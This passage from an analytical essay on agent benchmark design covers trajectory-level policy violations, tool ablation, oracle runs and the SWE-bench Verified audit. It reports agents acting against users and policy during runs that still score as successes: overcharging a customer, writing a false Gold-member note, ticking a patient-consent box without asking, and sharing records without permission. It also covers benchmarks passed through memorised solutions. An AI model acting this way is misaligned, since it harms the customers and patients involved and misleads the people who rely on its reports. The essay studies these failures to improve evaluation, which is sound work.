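The paper reports that the share of successes that were corrupt ranged from about 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral on the airline tasks. On the shop tasks, Mistral has a higher ordinary score than Kimi but a lower clean score.

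Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 of them. That is good evidence that the violations were real, but it doesn't show how serious they were, since a single fault under any heading was enough for a flag. Some were clearly serious. In one case, Mistral's agent charged a customer $209 after the customer had agreed to pay $69. In a less serious case, an agent using Kimi said that basic economy tickets can't be modified and left out an exception for cabin upgrades. The paper records a breach of policy in what the agent did or decided in 50 of the 131 cases, and even these include needless transfers to a human. The rest had only other faults, mostly inaccurate statements.

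Some corrupt successes occur because the scorer checks too little of the outcome. In one of the worst examples, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5's agent looked up her record, which listed her as "regular", and then passed her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. τ-bench gave the attempt full marks because the agent had looked up the record and left the database unchanged. But the note is part of what the agent produced, and a scorer could check it without examining the path.

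*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) found violations even more often. Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check trajectories against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect reward on 58 of the τ²-bench attempts the paper examined, and 48 of those (83%) contained at least one violation.

However, in 449 of the 723 violations counted for that model, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The agent's instructions forbid this, but the harm is hard to see. In the paper's main example, the agent tells a customer that it will make the two cancellations she asked for, and makes them in the same message. In another 11 violations, the agent did a sum itself when it should have used a calculator tool, though the sum in the example given, $248 + $259 = $507, is correct.

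AgentPex also marks agents down for departing from a plan that a language model has predicted. In the cancellation example, it penalises the agent for not looking up the reservations again afterwards. Doing so would have been prudent, but the requirement comes from the predicted plan, not the airline's rules. More worryingly, in seven instances o4-mini changed an account without the required identity check. Sharma and colleagues don't say how many of the 48 attempts contained a violation that serious, so the 83% figure doesn't show that most successes were unsafe.

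*BABA-Bench* gives better evidence of severity, because code checks each action when the agent takes it and the rules come from cases that expert advocates reviewed. Across fourteen models, 921 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of them (28%) broke at least one rule. In 164 of those 254, the agent acted without a permission it needed. Most permission failures in the benchmark concern the patient's consent, and the largest group is exchanges of patient information without that consent.

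Successful runs that broke a rule took 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that didn't. When the same model did the same case both with and without breaking a rule, the run that broke a rule was shorter in only a third of pairs, so these agents were not saving effort. Violations also became more common as the cases got harder, rising from 11% of successful runs on the light cases to 45% on the hard ones. An easy benchmark can therefore have few trajectory failures even when its scorer works perfectly.

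### Outcome, path or requirement

Bercovich quotes the Terminal-Bench 3 rubric, under which "a task cannot say 'use emacs to edit a file'", because an agent may use a different editor. The only exception is for checks that prevent cheating. Lu takes nearly the opposite view, that a perfect final answer should fail if the trajectory is wrong.

The case for grading outcomes is that designers are bad at foreseeing every good solution. Bercovich describes a task in which the agent had to set file permissions so that only certain people could perform certain operations. One set of tests checked whether the right people could perform them, and another checked the permission settings themselves. Other settings might have had the same effect, but the second set of tests would have failed an agent that used them.

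Outcome grading works well when the user cares only about the agent's final output. In Terminal-Bench 3.0, the agent works in one sealed-off environment and the scorer examines the resulting files in another. If the agent breaks something and then repairs it, nobody is worse off. Even there, the designers tell agents not to look online for solutions, which is a rule about how agents reach the result.

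In other work, the end state can hide the harm. An agent in *NFTBench* might give another account permission to transfer a token and later revoke that permission. The end state looks right, but the other account could have taken the token in the meantime. A grader that checked only the end state missed 239 of 254 such trajectories. Likewise, an agent that sends medical records to the wrong clinic can't take them back.

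A middle position is to enforce what the user or the policy required and leave the rest of the route free. For the installation task, that comes to three requirements: no network access after a refusal, a test run after the install, and a true report. The three approaches to scoring give different verdicts on the same attempts:

| Attempt | End state only | Lu's scorer | Stated requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
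| Follows the scripted route | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Goes straight to the offline install, then runs the tests | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Downloads packages after the refusal, installs offline, runs the tests | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Installs offline after the refusal, skips the tests, reports that they passed | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The last column seems right to me in every row, unless the user insisted on newer libraries. *BABA-Bench* applies much the same principle. It accepts alternative end states and any route to them, as long as the agent has the necessary permissions, has confirmed the facts it relies on and does nothing the case prohibits.

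Policies also contain trivial rules, such as the ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. A strict version of the middle position would enforce that ban and fail hundreds of harmless messages. Sharma and colleagues suggest that instructions should distinguish mandatory rules from advice. Until instructions do so, designers can ask of each rule whether anyone would be worse off if an agent broke it and still reached the same end state. If no one would, they can count the breach separately without failing the attempt. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for the goal, the constraints on the path and the evidence for the agent's claims, so a reader can see how much each one lowers the total.

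Benchmark designers also write the policies they enforce. A designer who wants to see a particular call can require it in the instructions. Failing an agent that omits the call is then fair, but the task now tests whether the agent follows instructions. Tying rules to an outside source limits this problem. Yu and colleagues link each of their 53 rules to a regulation and specify when the rule applies and what in the transcript would show compliance. They still fail a run for any breach, however slight, so their 14% needs the same caution as the AgentPex figure.

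Following rules more closely may be worthwhile even when the outcome looks fine, and agents can learn to do it. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a system that guides an agent through the whole workflow set by a policy. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, 56% of the guided agent's runs passed both the outcome check and every procedural check, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary agent.

If every agent breaks a rule, the rule is worth checking because it may be obscure or unfair. In one *BABA-Bench* case, all 16 runs got the patient everything required, but all 16 also submitted a false statement on a consent form. The form required the agent to confirm that the patient had reviewed when the authorisation would end and how to withdraw it. In the run that Vasudevan and colleagues examine, the agent ticked the box without asking the patient. The test was fair, since the requirement was written on the form,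 the patient was available to answer, and an automatic check had already found a permitted route that used only the agent's own tools and information. A scorer that checked only the outcome would have passed all 16 runs.

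## Passing without reading tool results

An agent can follow every rule about the steps it takes and still learn nothing from them. Lu's fourth warning sign is that an agent can pass without reading what its tools return. In the extreme case, the agent never calls a tool.

### How an agent that does nothing passes

An agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than a GPT-4o agent does. In those tasks, the airline's rules forbid what the customer asks for. A competent agent would look up the booking, read the rules and refuse. None of those steps changes the database, so a reasoned refusal and an empty response get the same score.

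Zhu and colleagues found that the silent agent also passes 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that prints the whole database passes 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks without having to understand any of the data, because the scorer for those tasks searches the reply for certain text from the database.

Later versions changed both the scoring and the tasks. *τ²-Bench* (2025) split the scoring into separate checks of the database, what the agent tells the customer, the actions it has to take, and plain-English statements about the conversation. A silent agent can fail any check a task includes, except the database check. For the third version, Sierra, the benchmark's publisher, adopted corrections that users had suggested. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counted changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks. Seven of the changed tasks had depended on ambiguous rules, and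 in all seven the fix changed the customer's instructions or the expected actions but not the rules.

None of this removed the original problem. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. An agent that did nothing passed the database check on 24 airline tasks and got full marks on 23 of them.

To fix such a task, designers can require something a silent agent can't do, such as telling the customer which rule prevents the change. They can also pair each impossible request with a nearly identical one that the rules allow, and give credit only for solving both, as Wang and colleagues do in their benchmark of digital tokens. A silent agent would fail the allowed request in every pair, so it would score zero.

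### Four ways to use a tool, and how to tell them apart

Most agents do call their tools, which makes it harder to see whether the results matter. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent how long she has to claim a cash refund. Many shops allow thirty days, so a model is likely to guess thirty. The agent might then do any of the following:

- It answers "thirty days" from memory, without opening the refund policy.
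- It opens the policy, but would answer "thirty days" whatever the policy said.
- It guesses thirty days, opens the policy to check, and finds that the guess was right.
- It guesses thirty days, finds that this shop allows only fourteen, and answers "fourteen days".

If the shop does allow thirty days, agents give the same correct answer whether they never open the policy, open it but ignore it, or check it. In a shop with a different limit, the agents that didn't check would get the answer wrong. The same agent may confirm its guess in one shop and correct it in another, so whether it confirms or corrects depends partly on the task. If every fact in a benchmark matches the models' default answers, agents have no chance to correct themselves.

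Each behaviour calls for a different experiment:

| Behaviour | Experiment | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent needs no tool call | Remove the tools | It still passes |
| It calls a tool but ignores the result | Keep the call and blank the result | Its answer stays the same |
| The result only confirms a guess | Keep the tool, but remove the material that supports the right answer | It can answer correctly without tools, but gives up that answer when it finds no support |
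| The result changes the answer | Compare which tasks it passes with and without tools | It passes only when it gets the result |

### Search agents that already know the answer

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long, persistent web browsing. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) checked this with a *closed-book* test, in which models had no tools and had to answer from memory. MiniMax M2.5 scored highest, at 44.5%.

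The test behind that figure was lenient in two ways. Each model had four attempts at a question and needed only one correct answer, and the instructions told it to make its "best educated guess" when it was uncertain. So MiniMax answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once, and it would probably do worse with a single attempt. Even so, a lucky guess is unlikely when the answer is an obscure name, and the model could not look anything up.

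Models differed widely in how much they knew. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% closed-book and 69.8% with search, a gain of 49.4 points. MiniMax gained 28.5 points, from 44.5% to 73.0%. These gains suggest that DeepSeek got far more out of browsing, although MiniMax also had less room to improve. The totals alone would suggest that MiniMax is slightly better at browsing.

#### Removing the evidence

The next experiment kept the agent's search tool but deleted the documents that supported the answers. It used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed library of documents and labels showing which ones support each answer. The library still contained the irrelevant documents and the "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help.

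All six models did worse with a search tool that couldn't find the answer than with no tool at all. Their average score fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2% with the evidence blocked. MiniMax fell furthest, to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 ended lowest, at 2.3%.

*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses they have already made, and that they lose direction when they find no confirmation. The agents did not simply ignore the search results, because their scores would then have stayed near the closed-book level.

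But the two conditions also used different instructions. The closed-book instructions pushed models to commit to a guess, while most models in the search condition had instructions to cross-check credible sources and note uncertainty. Some of the fall may come from agents declining to give an answer they couldn't support, which many users would want them to do. The hard negatives could also have misled an agent that was actually looking for new information. Rerunning the closed-book test with the more cautious instructions would show how much of the fall comes from the wording.

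The agents' trajectories offer some further support. The researchers traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from something it had retrieved. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agent used it within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time, depending on the model.

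Those rates may overstate the problem. They count retrievals, so an agent that finds the same page three times and uses it once scores 33%, even though it has all the evidence it needs. Starting from a hypothesis is also a normal way to do research, as long as the agent drops the hypothesis when the evidence goes against it. Counting where queries come from can't show whether the agent does this.

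#### Questions that models can't answer from memory

To test search without help from memory, the researchers wrote 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark. The facts come from public records of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, excluding the most famous events. One question gives the themes and two production companies of an eight-minute film and asks for its title. The film came out in March 2026, so a model whose training ended earlier couldn't have learned about it.

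Reviewers then looked for older pages with the same facts and rejected any question that could be answered without recent information. They also rejected a question if at least one of three testers solved it within half an hour.

All the models scored below 2% closed-book on the new questions. With search, the eleven models averaged 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Individual scores fell by 14 to 36 points. DeepSeek v3.2, which came last on BrowseComp, had the smallest drop and rose to sixth place.

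Lower scores could just mean that the new questions are harder. To check this, a separate group of people tried questions from both benchmarks using only web search, and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. These results suggest that scores fell because models could rely less on memory, rather than because the questions were harder.

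The comparison is imperfect because all the agents used the same search service, where obscure pages from the last few months may be harder to find than older ones. People may also have worked around gaps in the search results in ways the agents didn't. Still, with a closed-book score below 2%, memory is unlikely to explain the remaining successes, so the new benchmark is a better test of search.

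This protection is temporary, because models trained on pages from 2026 will have memorized some of the answers, and the closed-book score will rise. Designers therefore need to repeat the closed-book test for each new model and replace questions whose answers have been memorized.

### The tool-only solved set

Subtracting one total score from another shows how much tools help on balance, but not which tasks they help with. For that, designers have to compare results task by task. The *tool-only solved set* is the set of tasks that an agent passes with tools and fails without them. If T is the set it passes with tools and F is the set it passes without them, the tool-only solved set is T \ F, meaning everything in T that isn't also in F. The difference between the total scores is:

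|T| − |F| = |T \ F| − |F \ T|

The last term counts the tasks that the agent passes only without tools. Tools can make the agent fail, for instance by returning misleading results or using up its time.

Suppose an agent takes two benchmarks of 100 tasks each, and passes 60 tasks on both, with or without tools:

| Tasks passed | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| With tools and without | 60 | 35 |
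| Only with tools | 0 | 25 |
| Only without tools | 0 | 25 |
| Neither way | 40 | 15 |
| **Total with tools** | **60** | **60** |
| **Total without tools** | **60** | **60** |

The tools add nothing on benchmark A. They also appear to add nothing on benchmark B, but only because they help on 25 tasks and do harm on 25 others, which together make up half the benchmark. A's designers need to add tasks that require the tools. B already has some, and its designers should find out why the tools do harm on the other 25.

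Chance can also produce a tool-only solved set. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, ran the same database agent several times without changing anything. Its total score moved by at most 2.2 points, but 19–20% of the tasks changed outcome between any two runs. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, about 10 would pass only in the first run and about 10 only in the second. A tool-only solved set of 10 tasks, measured with one run per condition, could therefore be due to chance alone. The 25 on benchmark B would be harder to explain that way.

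#### Two agents that work with images

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures this set for DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that answer questions about images. Both can write short programs to crop or enlarge an image or do a calculation. In one example, the question is what a glove in a picture of street food is made of. The agent writes a program that displays the original picture unchanged, then answers. A model without tools gets the question right on the first attempt.

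Guo and colleagues tested the agents DeepEyesV2 and Thyme on 15 benchmarks of photographs, text in images, charts, and mathematical or logical problems. Each agent took the benchmarks once with its tools and once with an instruction not to write code. They also trained a separate model on similar material with the tool calls removed. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by the agent told not to write code, the separate model, or both. For Thyme the figure was 96.0%.

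The separately trained model makes these sets smaller, because it solves some problems that the original agents can't solve without tools. With that model left out, the results for each benchmark show that DeepEyesV2 solves about 85% of the same problems without tools, and Thyme about 91%. The overlap is still large overall, but tools may matter a good deal on some benchmarks. On MathVision, a hard mathematics benchmark, DeepEyesV2 loses 43% of its successes when it can't use tools.

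Thyme's 96.0% has a simpler explanation. It solved almost 17,000 problems when it had tools, but called one on only 804 problems in total. Its tool-only solved set contains about 680 problems that it got right with tools available and wrong without them. It called a tool on only about 36 of these, so on at least 640 it never used one. Chance or the change in instructions must explain why it solved those problems only when it had tools. Designers should count a task in the set only if the agent called a tool.

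DeepEyesV2 is more informative, because it called tools on over 28,000 problems. It was right both with and without tools on 52.3% of them, and wrong both ways on 29.0%. On 9.3% it was right only with tools, and on 9.4% it was right only without them. This is a real example of benchmark B, where gains and losses cancel out, although chance probably accounts for some of both.

#### Blanking the results

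Guo and colleagues also tested whether the agents used what their tools returned. They kept each tool call, replaced the result with an empty placeholder, and let the agent answer. DeepEyesV2's scores hardly changed. The largest fall was 4.2 points, on the mathematics benchmark MathVerse, and its scores rose slightly on two others.

Here, too, the totals were similar, but on the mathematical and logical problems, 17% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right when the tool results were blanked. Guo and colleagues don't report how often this happens between two identical runs, so it is unclear how much of the 17% comes from the missing results. Designers who use this test should also run the unchanged agent twice for comparison.

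A language model also judged what each tool call had contributed, and people checked 40% of its judgements. On problems that involved reading text in an image, it judged that 63.6% of DeepEyesV2's calls only confirmed what the agent already believed. Some calls supplied new, correct information that the agent used, but DeepEyesV2 had also solved 59.7% of the problems with such calls when it had no tools. An agent can therefore read an informative tool result properly even when the task doesn't require it.

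These findings come from two agents built on small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and the kind of task also limits how far they extend. The picture usually contains everything the agent needs to answer, and the tools mostly help it look more closely or calculate. An agent that needs a customer's order number, however, can't work it out by rereading the request. The study is good evidence that a tool call in a successful trajectory doesn't prove that the tool mattered, but it can't show how often other kinds of agent succeed without needing the tools they call.

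### Why removing a tool can mislead

You can test whether an agent needs a tool by removing the tool and measuring how much the score drops, a method researchers call *ablation*. But many tools both perform an action and return information to the agent, and ablation removes both at once.

Khoeurn and colleagues studied an agent that answers questions about databases by writing SQL queries. The agent starts with a list of everyday names for the data, but its queries need the real names of the tables and columns. One of its tools translates a structured request into SQL. The agent's instructions forbid it to look up the real names directly, so it can see them only in that tool's output.

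To separate the two, the researchers added a condition in which a read-only lookup gives the agent the real names but writes no SQL. They checked that the agent saw about as many of the relevant columns with the lookup as with the translator. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 197 tasks that use BigQuery, a large-scale database system:

| What the agent has | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The translator, which also shows the names | 64.8% |
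| A lookup that only shows the names | 83.1% |
| Neither | 58.2% |

The total effect of removing the translator splits into two parts:

64.8 − 58.2 = (64.8 − 83.1) + (83.1 − 58.2)

6.6 = −18.3 + 24.9

The agent was reading this tool's results and depended on them heavily. Seeing the names added 24.9 points, but having to get them through the translator took away 18.3. Ablation alone shows only the net difference of 6.6 points, which is small enough to be chance (p = 0.07), so a designer could easily conclude that the agent hardly needs what the tool returns.

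Ablation can also mislead in the other direction, by making a tool look necessary when it isn't. On a second set of 135 tasks, Gemini scored 76.8% without the translator, because it could often guess the real names. For example, the everyday name for an album's identifier was close to the real one, `AlbumId`. The researchers then replaced every table and column name with a meaningless code such as `c_06e4c`. The score dropped to 22.2% without the translator but was 79.0% with it. The simple lookup scored 87.4%, so the agent needed the real names but didn't need the translator to get them.

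The lookup beat the translator in all eight combinations of model and database that the study tried, and the difference was statistically significant in six. This doesn't show that translators are generally harmful, because the study covers only one agent and one family of databases. The translator also had known faults. It couldn't handle about one in ten of the business measures defined for the smaller databases, or about one in seven on BigQuery, so a better one might have helped.

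Anyone who removes a tool to test for this warning sign can use the same method. Some tools, such as a file viewer in a coding agent or a page reader in a web agent, may show the agent information that it can't get elsewhere. Removing one of these tools requires a third test condition that restores the information without the tool's other functions.

The renaming experiment also suggests that designers can make tasks harder to pass without reading by giving columns names that no model can guess, such as `c_06e4c`. Designers still have to check for leaks. Some of the remaining 22.2% came from sample queries that contained the new names, and on the 24 tasks without such leaks the agent failed all 72 attempts. Lu's refund task similarly makes the agent extract "014" from a token in the order record, which is an artificial step but one the agent can't pass without reading the record. This approach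 makes tasks less realistic, since many real databases have readable names and an agent that guesses them correctly saves some work.

### When it is fair to answer from memory

It's fair for an agent to answer from what it already knows. A doctor doesn't look up the normal human temperature, and someone who asks an agent a question usually wants the right answer, wherever it came from. On this view, *LiveBrowseComp* penalises models for being well informed.

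Whether the objection holds depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. The 44.5% of questions that MiniMax could answer without tools count as successes if the benchmark is meant to test whether an agent gives right answers, but not if it is meant to test whether an agent can find information. BrowseComp is meant to test browsing, so its scores should not rise because a developer has trained a model on more text. Publishing the closed-book score next to the full score (44.5% and 73.0% for MiniMax) would let readers judge agents by either standard.

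Prior knowledge can be part of the skill of finding things out. An expert searches better than a beginner because the expert knows which sources exist and which explanations are plausible. A coding agent needs to know how common libraries work, but recalling the published fix for a particular SWE-bench Verified task isn't part of that skill. It would make little sense to design a search benchmark on which knowledge gave no advantage, and designers only need to make sure that an agent can't pass on knowledge alone.

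Even for a benchmark that claims to test right answers, an agent's memory is unreliable for facts that change or differ from place to place. An agent that always answers "thirty days" will get a perfect score if every test shop has a thirty-day limit, but it will be wrong about shops with other limits and will give the same answer after a shop changes its policy.

Designers can test whether an agent reads the policy by giving half the shops an unusual limit, such as eleven days, and leaving everything else the same. An agent that relies on memory will fail in those shops, while one that reads the policy will pass in every shop. The task stays realistic because shops do have different policies, and the scorer doesn't need to check for any particular tool call.

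## Oracle success: what a perfect reference run proves

Any change that makes a task harder can also break it. Suppose a designer gives a shop an eleven-day refund limit but forgets to update the scorer, which still expects "thirty days". Agents that read the policy now fail while those that guess "thirty days" pass, and a drop in the score looks like added difficulty. Lu's target of 100% for an oracle agent is meant to catch such mistakes. The oracle opens the policy, answers "eleven days" and fails, so the designer learns of the problem before any model runs.

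### What an oracle agent is

An oracle agent is a script that carries out a known correct solution, with no model choosing the steps. It runs in the same environment as the agents under test, and the same scorer grades its result.

An oracle run can reveal a broken environment that a stored answer would miss. The task template in *How to Arbitrarily Increase the Difficulty of Agent Evaluation Sets* has separate fields for the expected final answer and the oracle's actions. In the library-installation task, the expected answer includes the command `npm ci --offline`. If someone emptied the local package store in a real sandbox, the stored answer would still look right, but an oracle would run the command and get an error.

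An oracle can't stand in for a human expert either, because it starts with the solution and may finish a very hard task in two seconds. An expert has to find a solution from the instructions, so the expert's time and mistakes are evidence of how hard the task is.

Researchers also use "oracle" for a best-of-many score, which counts a task as solved if any of several attempts passes, as though a perfect judge had picked the best one. This score describes a model rather than a benchmark. A model that passes each task 30% of the time would score about 97% with ten independent attempts per task (1 − 0.7¹⁰). In software testing, a "test oracle" is whatever decides whether a program's output is right, which in an agent benchmark is the scorer.

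### One oracle run

In the refund task with the timeout and the unverified record, an oracle run starts with a fresh copy of the environment, because a copy the author has worked in may contain a saved login or a leftover file that no agent will have. The script then follows the correct path, from the first lookup to the answer to the customer. Its calls should go through the same harness as an agent's, with the same permissions and time limit. Otherwise the run proves only that the task is possible under better conditions. The scorer then judges the run the same way it judges an agent's.

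Designers need to repeat the run because a single pass may be luck. Bercovich ran one task 25 times. The task was to train word2vec, a program that learns relations between words from text, and the test was whether the trained model gave "king" as an answer to "queen" minus "woman" plus "man". The rank of "king" among the model's answers varied from 1 to 40. With a top-ten cutoff, some of these runs would have failed, and a designer who tried the task once might not have noticed.

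To state what a pass proves, let C be the set of correct attempts at a task and P the set of attempts that the scorer passes. If the oracle's solution is correct and the scorer passes it, then:

C ∩ P ≠ ∅

A perfect oracle run shows that at least one path to success exists, that the environment permits it and that the scorer accepts it. This is useful to know when every model fails a task. But it doesn't show that the scorer is always right, which requires P = C, so that it passes every correct attempt and nothing else. A scorer that passed everything, including an agent that does nothing, would also give the oracle 100%.

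### When the oracle fails

Lu writes that the task or the scorer is broken if the oracle can't reach 100%. The script itself may also be at fault, or the machine it runs on. The point at which the run goes wrong usually narrows down the cause:

| What happens | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The oracle passes on some runs and fails on others | Timing, randomness or an unreliable outside service |
| A tool returns something the script doesn't expect | The environment has changed, or the script is out of date |
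| Every call works, but the end state is wrong | The script's solution is wrong |
| The end state is right, but the scorer rejects it | The scorer is wrong |

Bercovich tells these apart by running the oracle, opening the sandbox and trying the tests by hand. In the shop with the eleven-day limit, the policy and the oracle's answer agree, so the scorer must be at fault. A hurried designer might instead edit the oracle to answer "thirty days". The oracle would then pass, and the benchmark would reward a wrong answer. A 100% oracle success rate is evidence only if someone has confirmed, without relying on the scorer, that the oracle's solution is correct.

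Zhu and colleagues include an automatic oracle in their checklist for agent benchmarks to show that designers have set a task up correctly. They also advise designers to look into surprising results in pilot runs. If agents keep failing tasks that ought to be easy, the tasks may be impossible.

### ContractBench and DeployBench

Two benchmarks from 2026 report perfect oracle runs, and they got them in different ways.

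Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ContractBench*, test whether agents can handle things like download links that expire and that stop working if a single character changes. If a tool issues a link o at time t with a lifetime of τ, and the agent submits a link o′ at time t′, the attempt succeeds only if:

t ≤ t′ < t + τ and SHA-256(o′) = SHA-256(o)

SHA-256 is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, so the second condition checks that the agent copied the link exactly. In one example, three links expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. An agent that leaves the 10-second link until last starts on it after 16 seconds, when it has already expired. The correct solution takes the links in order of expiry. The clock is simulated, so a slow machine can't spoil a run.

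Each of the 33 tasks is a template, and a number called a seed sets its random details, such as the order of the links, the content of the tokens and small shifts in timing. The team admitted a task only if its oracle passed. They ran each oracle on ten seeds, and all 330 runs passed.

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a research paper, its code and a new virtual machine, and asks it to get the code running. A hidden scorer then runs a shortened version of one of the paper's experiments. For a paper on AdaLoRA, a method of adapting language models, the scorer trains a model for three steps on 64 examples and checks for new output files, including one that only a central part of the method produces. The team wrote a setup script by hand for each of the 51 tasks and ran it on a new machine, and all 51 passed.

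In both cases, a task was included only if its reference run succeeded, which guaranteed the 100%. The DeployBench team left out any paper whose results they couldn't reproduce, for example because the data had disappeared. The figure therefore covers only the tasks that were kept and doesn't measure how often the designers' first drafts were broken.

ContractBench has stronger evidence of repeatability than DeployBench. It runs its oracles and the models on the same ten fixed seeds, so the oracles have covered the versions of each task that the models face. The evidence is weaker for anyone who generates new versions, because if a task is impossible on one seed in ten, its oracle still has a 35% chance of passing on ten random seeds (0.9¹⁰). DeployBench is more realistic, but its oracles can go out of date. Its tasks involve installing drivers and downloading packages, and some of the software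 is more than ten years old. If a download disappears next year, a task that was sound in June 2026 will become impossible, as one task in CORE-Bench did. Maintainers therefore have to keep rerunning their oracles.

Oracle success is most informative for tasks that no model can pass. All 14 models with per-task results in the paper have a pass rate of zero on the same four of ContractBench's 33 tasks. The oracles pass these four, which shows that the server and the scorer both allow success. Without the oracles, designers would naturally suspect that the tasks were broken.

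Still, a script has advantages that a model lacks. In one of the four tasks, the agent has to carry a link of 8,192 characters through a long conversation. A script can store the link in a variable and send it back unchanged, but a model has to write it out again piece by piece unless it can save it to a file and does so. The oracle's success also doesn't show whether the instructions for the four tasks give an agent enough information. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, passed 77 of 99 attempts, or 77.8%. If the four tasks are unfair and are excluded, it passed 77 of 87, or 88.5%. Having a few people attempt the tasks would help determine whether they are fair, but the paper has no human baseline.

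### Solutions that start from the answer

An oracle's author knows what is wrong in the task, usually because they put it there. Bercovich warns that this knowledge gets into the solution. In an invoice-processing task, the author's solution might match misspelt entries by Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one word into another. This works because the author invented typing errors that the method can catch. Another author could have invented errors that it misses, and the instructions don't specify which kind to expect.

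Bercovich wants a reference solution to "solve the problem as an agent would", by running commands that reveal the fault before it applies the repair. If the script goes straight to the repair, the reviewer should ask how an agent could have known what to repair. In the refund task, an oracle with "014" written into its code would pass even if the token were missing from the order record and no agent could learn the number.

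Adding a few commands that inspect the system isn't enough, since a script can run them and ignore the results. Designers can check for this by changing what a tool returns, as Guo and colleagues did to check agents. If the token becomes "retry-window-027" and the policy tool now accepts only "027", a script that reads the record will pick up the new number, while a script with a fixed number will fail. ContractBench's seeds similarly change the content of the tokens from one version of a task to the next.

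An oracle that passes this test gets its facts from the environment. It may still satisfy requirements that exist only in the scorer.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a fix that developers made to one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the original bug report and the code from before the fix. The scorer runs tests that the agent never sees. Some fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken. The tests come from the same submission as the developers' fix, known as the gold patch, so an oracle that applies the gold patch passes.

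The benchmark had also gone through careful review. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500, which OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

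They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). OpenAI describes these 82 problems as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. The audit looked only at problems that a model often failed, so the rate can't be applied to the other 362. But the 82 alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark.

In 49 of them, the tests were too *narrow*: they enforced a detail of the developers' own repair. One problem concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a program. According to the bug report, the diagrams ignore type hints, the labels that say what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' repair added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which the bug report never mentions. If an agent repairs the diagrams correctly with a function of any other name, the tests stop with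 an import error before checking any diagrams.

In another 26, the tests were too *wide*, which means that they checked for things the description didn't ask for. One problem concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that solves equations of the form

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

According to the bug report, the function misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. For example, 0 solves x⁵ ≡ 289 (mod 17), because 289 = 17². The developers addressed this report and two others in a single submission, which also made the function work when the modulus isn't prime. The agent sees only this report, but the tests cover the repairs for all three. OpenAI saw models make the requested repair and still fail the tests. The remaining seven problems had other kinds of faults.

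Narrow and wide tests both fail agents that have done what the description asks, so they make models look worse than they are. Running the gold patch can't reveal either fault, because the gold patch has the right function name and fixes all three bugs. It was almost certain to pass from the start, so its success is very weak evidence about anyone else's solution.

### Memorised solutions

If those 82 problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Yet the best score had reached 95.5% by June 2026. A model with that score on all 500 problems fails about 22 of them, so it must pass about 60 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. Some may be easier than OpenAI thought. OpenAI allows that a model might happen to create a function called `get_annotation`. The models may also have seen the answers.

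OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that staff had judged almost impossible. One of the problems comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests for it require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter was added in about version 4.1 of Django, and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. This proves that the model had information about a later version of Django, as a well-informed developer would, but not that it had memorised this repair.

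For more direct evidence, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each problem's number, description, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated how much new information the answers contained, and another checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced gold patches or exact details of the descriptions for at least some problems.

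The published examples differ in how strongly they show that a model had seen a problem before. Gemini was given only a problem's number and asked to recite the problem and its repair. It named the right bug, in a check on usernames, and produced the corrected pattern. Nothing in the number hints at usernames, so Gemini must have seen the problem or its repair before. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker because the model was given part of the description, which mentioned an empty username. Its repair also covered an empty password, as the gold patch does.

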